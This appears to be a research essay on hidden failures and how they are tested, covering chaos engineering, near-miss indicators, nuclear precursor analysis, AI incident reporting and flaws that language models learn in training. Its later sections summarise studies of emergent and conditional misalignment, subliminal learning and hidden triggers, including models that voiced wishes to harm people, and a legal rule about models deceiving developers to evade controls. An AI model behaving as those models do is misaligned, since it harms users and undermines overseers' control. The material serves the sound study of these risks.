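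Deterministic simulation testing is better suited to timing faults. Engineers run the whole system inside a program that simulates the clock, network and disks, and derives every delay and failure from one starting number, the seed. The same seed always produces the same events, so engineers can replay a rare failure. They can also try many seeds overnight, because a simulated clock can skip the waiting. A simulation of AWS's three Enactors with random delays might well have found the race condition. However, a simulator includes only the kinds of delay and failure that its builders thought of. The hospital also couldn't run a supplier's language model inside one, although it could replay the model's earlier answers.

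### Failures that outlast their trigger

At the end of a chaos experiment, engineers remove the fault and expect the system to recover. In a metastable failure, the system stays overloaded after the trigger has gone. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), drawing most of them from public incident reports. They attribute at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade to metastable failure. The reports were often vague, so some of the 22 are only plausible cases.

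Huang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests go unanswered, the programs that sent them try again, and the load rises to 1,400. When the service's capacity returns to 1,000, the retries keep the load above what it can handle. The second stage of the 2025 AWS outage looks similar, because EC2 kept putting expired claims back in its queue.

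A single setting, such as queue size, can determine whether a system recovers from a temporary overload. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could answer ten requests a second and normally received five. If an answer took more than five seconds, the client retried, up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to five. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it had still not recovered half an hour later.

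A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, but the client gives up on a request after five seconds, long before the server reaches a new one. Each original request can become six, which raises the load from five a second to as many as 30. A queue of 35 clears in three and a half seconds, within the client's limit.

An experiment with a shorter overload, or with the smaller queue, might have passed and given false reassurance. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, think it is infeasible to find these failures by testing alone because there are too many settings to try. They use a mathematical model, which takes seconds, to identify dangerous settings, then check those in simulations and on real equipment. Their published example covers only one simple server, but the method gives engineers a specific way to look for a fault that no individual component contains.

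### Faults nobody injects, and results that expire

Engineers inject only the kinds of fault they think of. Basiri and colleagues recommend drawing on past outages, which helps with problems that have happened before. Azure's engineers probably would not have thought to inject a repair request for a whole data centre.

Alvaro and Tymon have a partly convincing reply. They argue that engineers don't have to imagine every cause, because a program that calls another one can receive only an error, a corrupted answer or a delay. They conjecture that injecting only delays, at the boundaries between components, would expose most faults in the code that handles failures. This fits the Logstash anomaly well, because a delay in one program eventually held up everything else, but it doesn't fit the hospital's limit of fifty entries, where the retrieval program returns promptly and without an error.

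Passing an experiment also becomes weaker evidence of resilience as the system changes. Netflix's engineers changed their system hundreds of times a day, so Basiri and colleagues advise running experiments automatically and continuously. Some experiments are too disruptive for that, such as rehearsing the loss of an entire Amazon region, which Netflix did about once a month. Even at 200 changes a day, engineers would make about 6,000 changes between rehearsals.

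### Bad tool replies and stale records

Researchers have recently begun to inject faults into AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as databases and search engines. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) claims to be the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate these agents.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) analysed 57,240 discussion threads to choose realistic faults for *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. The threads were about tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The researchers then injected a mix of faults similar to the one in the threads, 71% of them explicit error messages, while agents worked on 25 tasks. The full experiment had 1,350 runs across two models and three agent frameworks. With faults injected, the average task-completion score given by a judging model fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23.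 The model with 120 billion parameters tolerated faults no better than the one with 20 billion.

That drop does not show that the agents reacted badly, because most of the injected faults were permanent, and an agent that honestly reports a broken tool still can't finish the task. The mix of faults probably also contains too few silent ones, because people report the faults they notice.

Agents handled silent faults worst in *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), which tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. Mazumder and Lia recorded an agent's normal run, then repeated it with one tool reply changed. The agents responded acceptably in 184 of 200 runs when a tool timed out, returned an error or changed its format, but in only 95 of 200 when the tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data.

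In one scenario, five agents had to find India's current population, and the altered reply gave the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, along with the year. Three of the agents still presented the figure as current, while the other two gave a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion. Retrying a failed call raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from three out of ten to ten out of ten. Retrying didn't help with stale data, because the tool returned the same old record. The hospital should therefore worry more about a retrieval program that returns old entries than about one that crashes.

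Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and injected only one fault at a time. Several of the models in these two studies are well behind today's best, so the exact scores may be out of date.

Agents complicate fault injection in another way, because their choices affect what evidence they see. Suppose a tool reports that it has changed an airline reservation when it hasn't. An agent that reads the reservation again before replying can discover the error, but another agent may never check. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,191 runs with injected faults of this sort. In 44 of them, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. In 17 of those 44 runs, the agent already had the evidence when it first used the false information. In the other 27, the evidence appeared only later, and a compulsory check before the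 agent replied might have helped.

Even a fault that someone injected can be hard to recognise afterwards. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault into systems of cooperating agents, then asked language models to identify each fault from the record of the run. The best model named the right type in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 10% for guessing. The models almost never recognised a bypassed guardrail, where a safety check had let a forbidden request through. The record shows only that the request passed the check, so a reviewer has to know that the check should have blocked it.

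### When the supplier changes the model

The hospital's test results could become outdated even if its own staff changed nothing, because suppliers sometimes update a model without changing the address customers use to reach it, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). An update can also improve the average while making some answers worse. If the old version gets 900 of the hospital's 1,000 test lists right and the new one gets 930, the new version might have corrected 50 lists and got 20 others wrong that the old one had right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign, such as low confidence, that identified these newly wrong answers across the updates and benchmarks it covered. To find them, the hospital would have to run both versions on the same cases and compare the lists one by one.

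Sometimes the supplier withdraws a model altogether, which amounts to a fault injection that the customer didn't plan. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied public code changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date. Only 40% of these late changes were clearly repairs to a working service, so the 82% isn't the share of applications that broke. In 8% of the replacements checked by hand, the application had failed silently. One program that identified breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time, because its error handler returned a fixed answer when the model was missing. Its developers could have discovered this beforehand by cutting off the model for a minute in a test.

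All these experiments change a model's surroundings or replace the model. To expose a rare flaw that a model learned in training, a tester instead has to find an input that triggers it.

### A countermeasure to dark debt?

The Netflix results strengthen the case against SNAFUcatchers' claim that dark debt has no specific countermeasure. Testing error handlers exposes single weak parts, but lineage-driven fault injection also found dangerous combinations of faults at Netflix, where engineers were already experienced in breaking their own systems. The work on metastable failures also counts against the claim, but it is weaker evidence because its published example is a simulated server.

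A defender of the claim could answer that each experiment causes an anomaly, which then reveals the debt, as the STELLA report says. On this reading the claim holds as worded, but it is much less discouraging, because an anomaly that engineers cause on a weekday morning, for a fraction of a percent of their customers, is much better than one that occurs unexpectedly.

The three workshop anomalies suggest what deliberate fault injection can and can't find. Delaying Logstash on a test system would probably have exposed the first problem. Stopping the outside message queue would have shown the Travis CI team how much depended on it, though perhaps not that the console could show a failing queue as healthy. The Apache anomaly would have been harder to find this way, because it began with a routine change that nobody would have listed as a fault to inject. Trying the change on two or three servers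 first would have exposed the problem, but Chef's default setting prevented that.

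## Whether near misses and indicators measure hidden risk

Fault injection finds particular faults, but a hospital manager may also want to know whether the whole system is becoming safer or more dangerous. Serious accidents are too rare to show this quickly, so safety managers use leading indicators, measurements meant to show rising risk before an accident. If latent conditions accumulate, and people can detect them in advance as Reason claimed, some indicator ought to rise with them.

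### Tripod Delta

Shell paid for one attempt to measure latent conditions directly. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, in the second half of the 1980s it engaged Willem Wagenaar of Leiden University, who invited Reason to join a team that included Jop Groeneweg and Patrick Hudson. The team's questionnaire method, Tripod Delta, sorts latent conditions into 11 general failure types: design, hardware, maintenance, housekeeping, procedures, training, communication, organisation, incompatible goals, conditions that encourage error, and defences.

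The questions ask staff about things they can observe, not about how safe they feel. One question for the invented hospital might be "In the past month, did you have to phone a ward because your screen lacked something you needed?" If each failure type has 20 questions, and staff give unfavourable answers to 14 on communication and five on training, the scores are 70% and 25%. A bar chart of all 11 scores is the site's profile. Managers work on the two or three worst types and repeat the questionnaire some months later.

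This could reveal the pharmacist's phone calls even if nobody knew about the limit of fifty entries. A score of 70% suggests that communication needs attention before training does, but it is not a probability and does not show whether the hospital is more dangerous than the one across town.

Reason's own test was whether places with bad ratings go on to have more accidents. Published evidence on this appears thin, partly because serious accidents are rare. Suppose researchers follow 100 sites that together have two serious accidents a year, and the half with bad ratings has twice the risk of the other half. After ten years they could expect about 13 accidents in the bad half and seven in the good half, a gap that chance could easily produce. To get larger numbers, researchers count smaller accidents, but then they have to assume that small accidents reveal something about large ones.

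### Heinrich's triangle

That assumption goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked in insurance and devised the domino model. In 1931 he estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) gives later versions of this triangle of ratios. Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found that for each serious injury there were ten minor injuries, 30 incidents with property damage and 600 without visible damage. West German records suggested 70,000 near accidents for each death. The ratios evidently depend on the work and on what people count.

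Many safety managers concluded that reducing the near misses at the bottom of the triangle would also reduce the serious accidents at the top. Wright points out that this requires a stable ratio between the two, which none of these studies showed. She distinguishes this claim from the common cause hypothesis, which holds that near misses and serious accidents have the same kinds of causes.

Suppose the invented hospital records 1,000 errors in draft lists a year, of which 900 are misspelt drug names and 100 are missing drugs. A spelling checker removes 90% of the misspellings. The total falls by 81%, but the checker doesn't catch missing drugs, so just as many patients go home without their blood thinners.

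Heinrich supported the common cause hypothesis with an analysis of 50,000 accidents, but he allowed only one cause per accident and seems to have assigned every cause himself. His co-authors rejected the hypothesis in the 1980 edition of his book, published after his death. They noted that electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries. Handling materials caused 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of the worst cases.

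Wright replies that citing such figures confuses the severity of accidents with their causes. She has a point, since poor training could contribute to both an electrocution and a strained back. But a manager who tracks total injuries, most of them strained backs, will still learn little about whether the wiring is safe.

Wright also cites oil industry figures that Groeneweg used. The number of injuries that kept people off work had a correlation of 0.66 with the number of deaths. For injuries that only moved people to other duties, the correlation was 0.47. Squaring these values suggests that the first count accounts for about 43% of the variation in deaths and the second for 22%. Companies recorded the milder injuries inconsistently, which probably lowered the second correlation.

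### A test on British trains

Wright tested the common cause hypothesis on 240 incidents at one British railway company and published the test in a 2004 article with Tjerk van der Schaaf. She divided the incidents into those with deaths or injuries, those with damage, and near misses. Some reports came from management and others from CIRAS, a confidential reporting scheme that ScotRail piloted in 1996. She chose from a list of 21 causes, assigning about three to each incident and 750 in all, and compared how often each cause appeared at the three levels of severity.

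Only three of the 21 differed significantly: training, procedures, and "knowledge-based" errors, which people make when they have to reason through an unfamiliar situation. Wright called this qualified support for the hypothesis. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) later tested it on Dutch trains that had passed a red signal, and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses.

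These results are encouraging for near-miss schemes, but the British test could easily have missed real differences. If a cause contributed to 10% of near misses and 20% of accidents, a standard test with 80 incidents in each group would fail to detect the difference more than half the time. Two of the three causes that did differ, training and procedures, are also the sort of latent condition that an indicator ought to detect. The test also compared causes one at a time, but hidden faults often do harm only in combination.

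### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and caught fire. The refinery's injury rate had looked good. Investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board and by a panel under former Secretary of State James Baker both found that BP had relied on injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe.

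An injury rate mostly reflects falls, cuts and strains. Training people to hold the handrail will lower it but won't make the tower any harder to overfill. Operators had overfilled the tower during earlier start-ups, and the stack had released flammable vapour before. These events were more relevant warnings, but they did not affect the injury rate because nobody had been hurt.

The refinery and railway results are compatible because Wright compared near misses and accidents involving trains, while BP used one kind of accident to judge its risk of another. Heinrich originally restricted his ratio to accidents of the same kind involving the same person, and later users should have kept that restriction. A near miss is informative about a disaster when it is an early part of the same sequence of events.

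### How close a reactor came to core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further. Its precursor programme calculates how likely each event it examines at a nuclear power plant was to end in core damage, the overheating of the reactor's fuel. An expert committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations.

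The first is for equipment that was out of order while nothing else went wrong. The analysts estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage during the time it existed. At the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, for example, an emergency generator was unable to do its job for 96 days. Suppose (the rates are invented) that the probability of core damage is normally 1 in 100,000 a year and rises to 3 in 100,000 without that generator. The increase over 96 days is then

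(3 − 1) / 100,000 × 96 / 365 = 0.0000053,

or about five in a million. The NRC counts anything from one in a million upwards as a precursor.

The second calculation is for events such as a loss of outside power. In August 2020 a storm with winds of over 100 miles an hour damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Both emergency generators started and kept running. Debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water for one of them, but operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned to the safety equipment after about 25 hours, and the core was not damaged.

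Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, nevertheless put the probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000. He took the storm and the power loss as given, then added up the probabilities of the sequences of further failures that could have led to core damage. In the most likely sequence, which made up about 35% of the total, both generators fail, two systems that pump water into the reactor at high pressure also fail, and operators cannot restore power within 30 minutes. Without the plant's additional backup pumps and generators, the probability of core damage would have been about ten times higher.

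A simple count of precursors would hide such differences, because it would give the Duane Arnold storm the same weight as a faulty fan controller. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). The programme screened out 141 of them and found nine precursors among the other 24, plus a tenth that came from an inspection. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them, including the storm, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about as much risk as 67 of the others.

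The NRC also looks for faults that overlapped in time. If two pumps were each unable to work for three months, starting at different times, analysts look for the weeks when both were out and calculate the risk for that period separately. This comes close to measuring how often the holes in Reason's slices line up. In 2002 the programme estimated that several faults at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, including cracked nozzles on the reactor vessel and a drain that debris might have blocked, had together raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000, although no accident had occurred.

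These numbers are less exact than they look. There was little experience with the additional emergency equipment at Duane Arnold, so Hunter assumed it would fail three times as often as permanent equipment. A larger limitation is that a model includes only the failures its builders have thought of. Most of the NRC's models also leave out fires and floods inside the plant, which analysts have to judge separately. Precursor analysis measures dark debt poorly because a vulnerability nobody has recognised adds nothing to the calculated risk. It is much better at showing how few safeguards remained after faults that people found.

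### Why near misses can make people bolder

A near miss can be good news or bad news, because the system failed partway but the damage stopped. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge a manager whose spacecraft mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same decisions each time, but participants rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than like the one who failed.

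In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that might damage it. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through similar weather were more willing to drive on. They had the same figures for the chance of damage as everyone else, so the earlier escapes should not have changed their estimate, but the danger seems to have felt smaller to them.

These exercises involved no real spacecraft, but NASA's history partly fits their results. Safe returns with damaged O-rings reassured many of the shuttle's managers, while Roger Boisjoly and some other engineers grew more alarmed. In later work on hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague found that the effect can reverse when people hear how close the harm came to happening. A hospital that circulates near-miss reports should therefore describe what would have happened to the patient, because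 staff who read only "pharmacist corrected the list" may conclude that the system works.

### More reports, more risk or more candour

Even a hospital that uses its reports well can misread their number, because it depends on both how many events happen and what share of them people report. Suppose 200 drafts a year omit a drug and staff report 20% of these omissions, or 40. The next year, the hospital promises not to punish anyone. Omissions fall to 150, but staff report 60% of them, so the number of reports rises to 90 even though the drafts have improved.

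If managers set a target for fewer reports, they would probably get fewer, mostly because staff would report less of what they saw. To tell whether omissions are rarer or just reported less often, the hospital needs a second count that doesn't depend on staff coming forward. It could have a pharmacist compare a random sample of drafts with the patients' full files. If she finds 50 omissions and staff had already reported 30 of them, then staff report about 60% of omissions, so 90 reports would imply about 90 / 0.6 = 150 omissions.

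Confidential schemes such as CIRAS have an advantage over anonymous ones here, because their staff can interview the person who reported an event and ask how often the same thing has happened before.

### What AI incident databases and laws count

Public records of AI incidents depend heavily on what reaches the news. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, accepts reports of harm and near harm. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories and distinguishes incidents from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Both definitions can include near misses, but a pharmacist quietly restoring a missing drug would not make the news. The databases also do not record how often people use each system, so a rising count may reflect more use, more press interest or more danger.

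The new laws could produce better records, but they mostly require reports of harm.

| Law | Reporting duty applies to | Date | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as recruitment or medical devices | Rules for these systems postponed to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028 | No. A "serious incident" must have led to death, serious harm or another listed damage |
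| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models | Since 2 August 2025 | No, under the same definition |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable | Since 1 January 2026 | Rarely |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | From 1 January 2027 | Rarely, it appears |

The National Law Review reported the European postponement in July 2026. California's exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must report such deception even if nobody was hurt, normally within 15 days. New York allows 72 hours. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have covered more near misses, including failures of a developer's controls that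 showed an increased risk of critical harm, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

Under the European definition, the invented hospital's supplier might have to report a patient's blood clot if the product counts as high-risk, but it would not have to report the hundred lists that a pharmacist corrected beforehand. Nuclear operators have a much wider reporting duty. They must report certain equipment failures that they find in routine tests, and these failures make up most of the NRC's precursors for 2024.

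### A precursor measure for the discharge list

The hospital could begin without waiting for a law. Suppose the program drops the note about the blood thinner and the pharmacist happens to remember the patient. Following the NRC's second calculation, an analyst takes the omission as given and asks what else had to go wrong. The pharmacist's memory would fail in, say, four cases out of five, because her screen gives her no help. The nurse would miss the omission in nine cases out of ten. Two in 100 patients who go without the drug would have a clot. The probability of harm was then

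0.8 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0144,

or about one in 70. An analyst who assumed that the pharmacist and the nurse each miss one omission in 100, whatever its cause, would get one in 500,000. The two estimates for the same near miss differ by a factor of 7,200, because only the first allows for the records that the safeguards share.

To make such estimates routinely, the hospital would need:

- a definition of the outcome to avoid, as specific as core damage, such as a patient going home without a necessary drug
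- a record of every correction, with the step that caught the error and the information that made this possible
- a map of which safeguards use the same data, model or supplier
- the versions of the model, prompt and retrieval program behind each list, so that analysts can work out how many patients a fault exposed
- regular checks of a random sample against the full files, for errors that nobody caught

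The probabilities are harder to obtain than the records. The NRC has decades of experience with pumps and generators, which change slowly. A supplier may replace the hospital's model before staff have seen enough rare errors to estimate how often they happen. After each replacement, the hospital would have to treat the old error rates as guesses about the new model. It could keep more of what it had learned about the pharmacist's screen and the nurse's conversation, since a new model leaves those unchanged.

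## Flaws learned by AI models as latent conditions

A new model can also bring errors that nobody put into it. Suppose the invented hospital raises its limit of fifty entries, so that early notes now reach the model. A few weeks later, another patient goes home without her blood thinner. The model had received the doctor's note, but the doctor had written "held" instead of "paused". The supplier had trained the model on old discharge lists from a surgical ward, where doctors mostly wrote "held" about painkillers that patients would not need again, so the model had learned to leave out drugs marked "held".

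This is a learned flaw, an unwanted behaviour that a model acquires in training and shows only in some contexts. Like a latent condition, it went unnoticed and did no harm until something triggered it, in this case a particular word. The comparison matters because Reason thought people could find a latent condition by looking for the weakness itself, without guessing its trigger.

### No line of code to find

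A language model calculates each next word from billions of numbers called parameters. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the word that follows in a text, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. Each example changes many parameters, and each parameter affects many behaviours. The hospital's engineers could search the retrieval program for the number fifty, but they can't search the model for a rule about "held", because the habit is the combined effect of small adjustments from thousands of lists.

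The context activates the habit because the model computes its output from every word in the prompt. If the note contains "paused", the model will probably keep the drug, but if it contains "held", the model may be more likely to leave it out. Models also usually choose among likely words partly at random, so the same file could produce a wrong list today and a correct one tomorrow.

### Models that tie on the test

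A much simpler model shows how such a flaw can pass every test. It gives each drug a score and leaves the drug off the list if the score is above one half:

score = a × (the note says "held") + b × (the drug's end date has passed)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the two statements were always both true or both false on the surgical ward, because every held painkiller had an end date that had passed. The model should give these drugs a score of 1 and all others a score of 0, so any values of a and b that add up to 1 fit the records perfectly.

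| a | b | Held painkiller, end date passed | Held blood thinner, no end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Score 1, correctly left out | Score 0, correctly kept |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Score 1, correctly left out | Score 0.5, on the borderline |
| 1 | 0 | Score 1, correctly left out | Score 1, wrongly left out |

More records from the same ward could not distinguish these three versions. This problem is called underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Which one it produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers it starts from. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that the problem was common in the AI systems of the time.

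D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, five times with different random numbers, then adapted each copy to a task 20 times, which gave them 100 models per task. All 100 did about equally well on the usual test. The researchers also measured how closely each model's associations between gender and profession followed the real share of women in those professions. A model that ignored gender would score about zero.

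| Task | Score on the usual test | Correlation with the share of women in each profession |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how similar two sentences are | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.960 to 0.965 | 0.26 to 0.51 |

A model's test score gave little indication of how much it relied on gender. The experiment shows that models with the same test score can differ in this way, but not how often the difference harms anyone, because BERT is tiny by today's standards and the researchers measured gender associations with artificial sentences.

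Comparing several copies of a model would probably expose the confusion over "held", because the copies would give different answers about the blood thinner, but it would not expose every learned flaw. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink predicted cancer in the training pictures, so training could lead every copy to rely on it. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to test a model on the patients they will use it for, in the setting where they will use it.

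### A preference passed on through numbers

An inspector might hope to find learned flaws by reading the training data. Cloud and colleagues weakened that hope in 2025 with experiments on what they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the method and repeat it with openly available models:

1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love an animal such as the wolf, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
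2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

The student model sometimes acquires the teacher's preference, even though it was trained only on numbers. But this effect depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The table shows how often Nief and colleagues' student models mentioned wolves when the training settings stayed the same. The untrained model mentioned them 8.9% of the time.

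| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested as "ChatGPT" | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |

An ordinary sentence about the model's name therefore worked as a trigger. A tester who left it out would have seen almost nothing unusual.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a training method that reduces the computing needed by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of new ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, so they call it an artefact of LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect when they trained all the parameters of a small model with 160 million. They also found that it can pass between different models,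 though much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and among these the typical increase was 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random numbers and read their training text in a different order, the figures were 19% and less than one point.

Subliminal learning is therefore real but fragile in the models that outsiders can examine. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found it more reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. A love of wolves is also a harmless trait. The main lesson for inspectors is that training data can look harmless line by line and still change a model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) also point this out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*.

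### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as expressing a wish to harm people. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

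Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. They trained one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentences, three times each, and another model rated the answers from 0 to 10. When one sentence began with a friend's betrayal, a copy trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the friend with a gun.

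GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both training runs. Another study of open models found misaligned answers well under 1% of the time, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). So the effect is far from universal, but it may be worse in larger models, which companies most want to use.

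The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping early while keeping at least 90% of the skill. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this without a larger loss of skill. Many of the test sentences were themselves about safety and harm, which makes this result less surprising.

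### Retraining that hides a flaw

A hospital that trains a model on its old records might unknowingly include some reckless advice among the good. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested such mixtures in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. GPT-4o trained on these recipes gave no misaligned answers to the researchers' standard questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when they mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

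Further training on good examples did not reliably remove the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. These models could pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task. This is probably because the new examples contained no such prompts. A model that behaves well in conversation and badly around code fits all of those examples, just as several values of a and b fitted the surgical ward's records.

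They also tried inoculation prompting, which adds to the training prompts a statement that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case. The models then behaved well without that statement, but similar statements, including some with the opposite meaning, could trigger the bad behaviour. Early stopping may have a related weakness. Under hostile prompts, one of the models whose training Schreiber and Goldstein had stopped early behaved much like its fully trained version.

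Retraining can also replace one flaw with another. Suppose the supplier corrects the simple scoring model by changing a from 1 to 0 and b from 0 to 1. The blood thinner returns to the list, but so does every held painkiller whose end date a doctor forgot to enter. Adjusting a real language model affects many behaviours at once, and nobody can list them beforehand. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement.

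### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Even a large test can easily miss a rare trigger. Suppose a model shows a flaw in one context per million, and a tester tries 10,000 prompts chosen at random from real use. The chance that at least one of them reveals the flaw is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. If people use the model 50 million times a day, the flaw appears about 50 times a day.

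A test that finds no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 prompts would find no failures about 5% of the time (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05). A tester who finds none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In general, this limit is about three divided by the number of prompts tested.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with 50 million uses |
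|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 1,500,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 50 |

These limits hold only if the test prompts are a fair sample of real use and the tester recognises every failure. The invented hospital can't rely on either assumption. For example, a tidy medication list that omits a blood thinner looks correct unless someone compares it with the patient's file.

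The hospital would also learn little from its own experience. It sends home 20,000 patients a year, so a flaw that affects one list in a million would appear there about once in 50 years. A supplier serving 2,500 such hospitals would produce 50 bad lists a year, but nearly all would be at different hospitals, so each would look like an isolated mistake.

Testers are much more likely to find a flaw if they know which topic triggers it. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is about a fishing trip, and the model trained on poisonous recipes gives misaligned answers to 8.7% of these prompts and to no others. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would have about an 8% chance of exposing the flaw, while 100 prompts about fishing trips would almost certainly expose it. But Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask about the sea because they had written the recipes.

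### Faults around the model

A run of bad answers can come from faults in the software and settings that run a model, as well as from flaws the model has learned. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that affected its Claude models. Users began to complain in early August 2025, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints.

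| Fault | When it affected users | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September and completed it on 18 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests at first, and to 16% of them in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting on servers that used one type of chip | 25 August to 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
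| A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions | From late August to 4 September for one model and 12 September for another | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely word occasionally disappeared, and they added a workaround. The following August they corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been masking the deeper compiler bug. UK air traffic control had similarly depended on an unrecognised safeguard. The compiler bug was also hard to reproduce, because it could appear or vanish depending on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

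Anthropic attributes the slow detection partly to noisy tests. Claude often recovered from a single mistake, so the tests missed the damage, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The small share of affected requests probably also made detection harder. If 0.8% of answers were misrouted and those answers scored ten points lower on a test, the average would fall by only 0.08 points. Anthropic wrote this account itself, and it does not measure how much worse the answers were.

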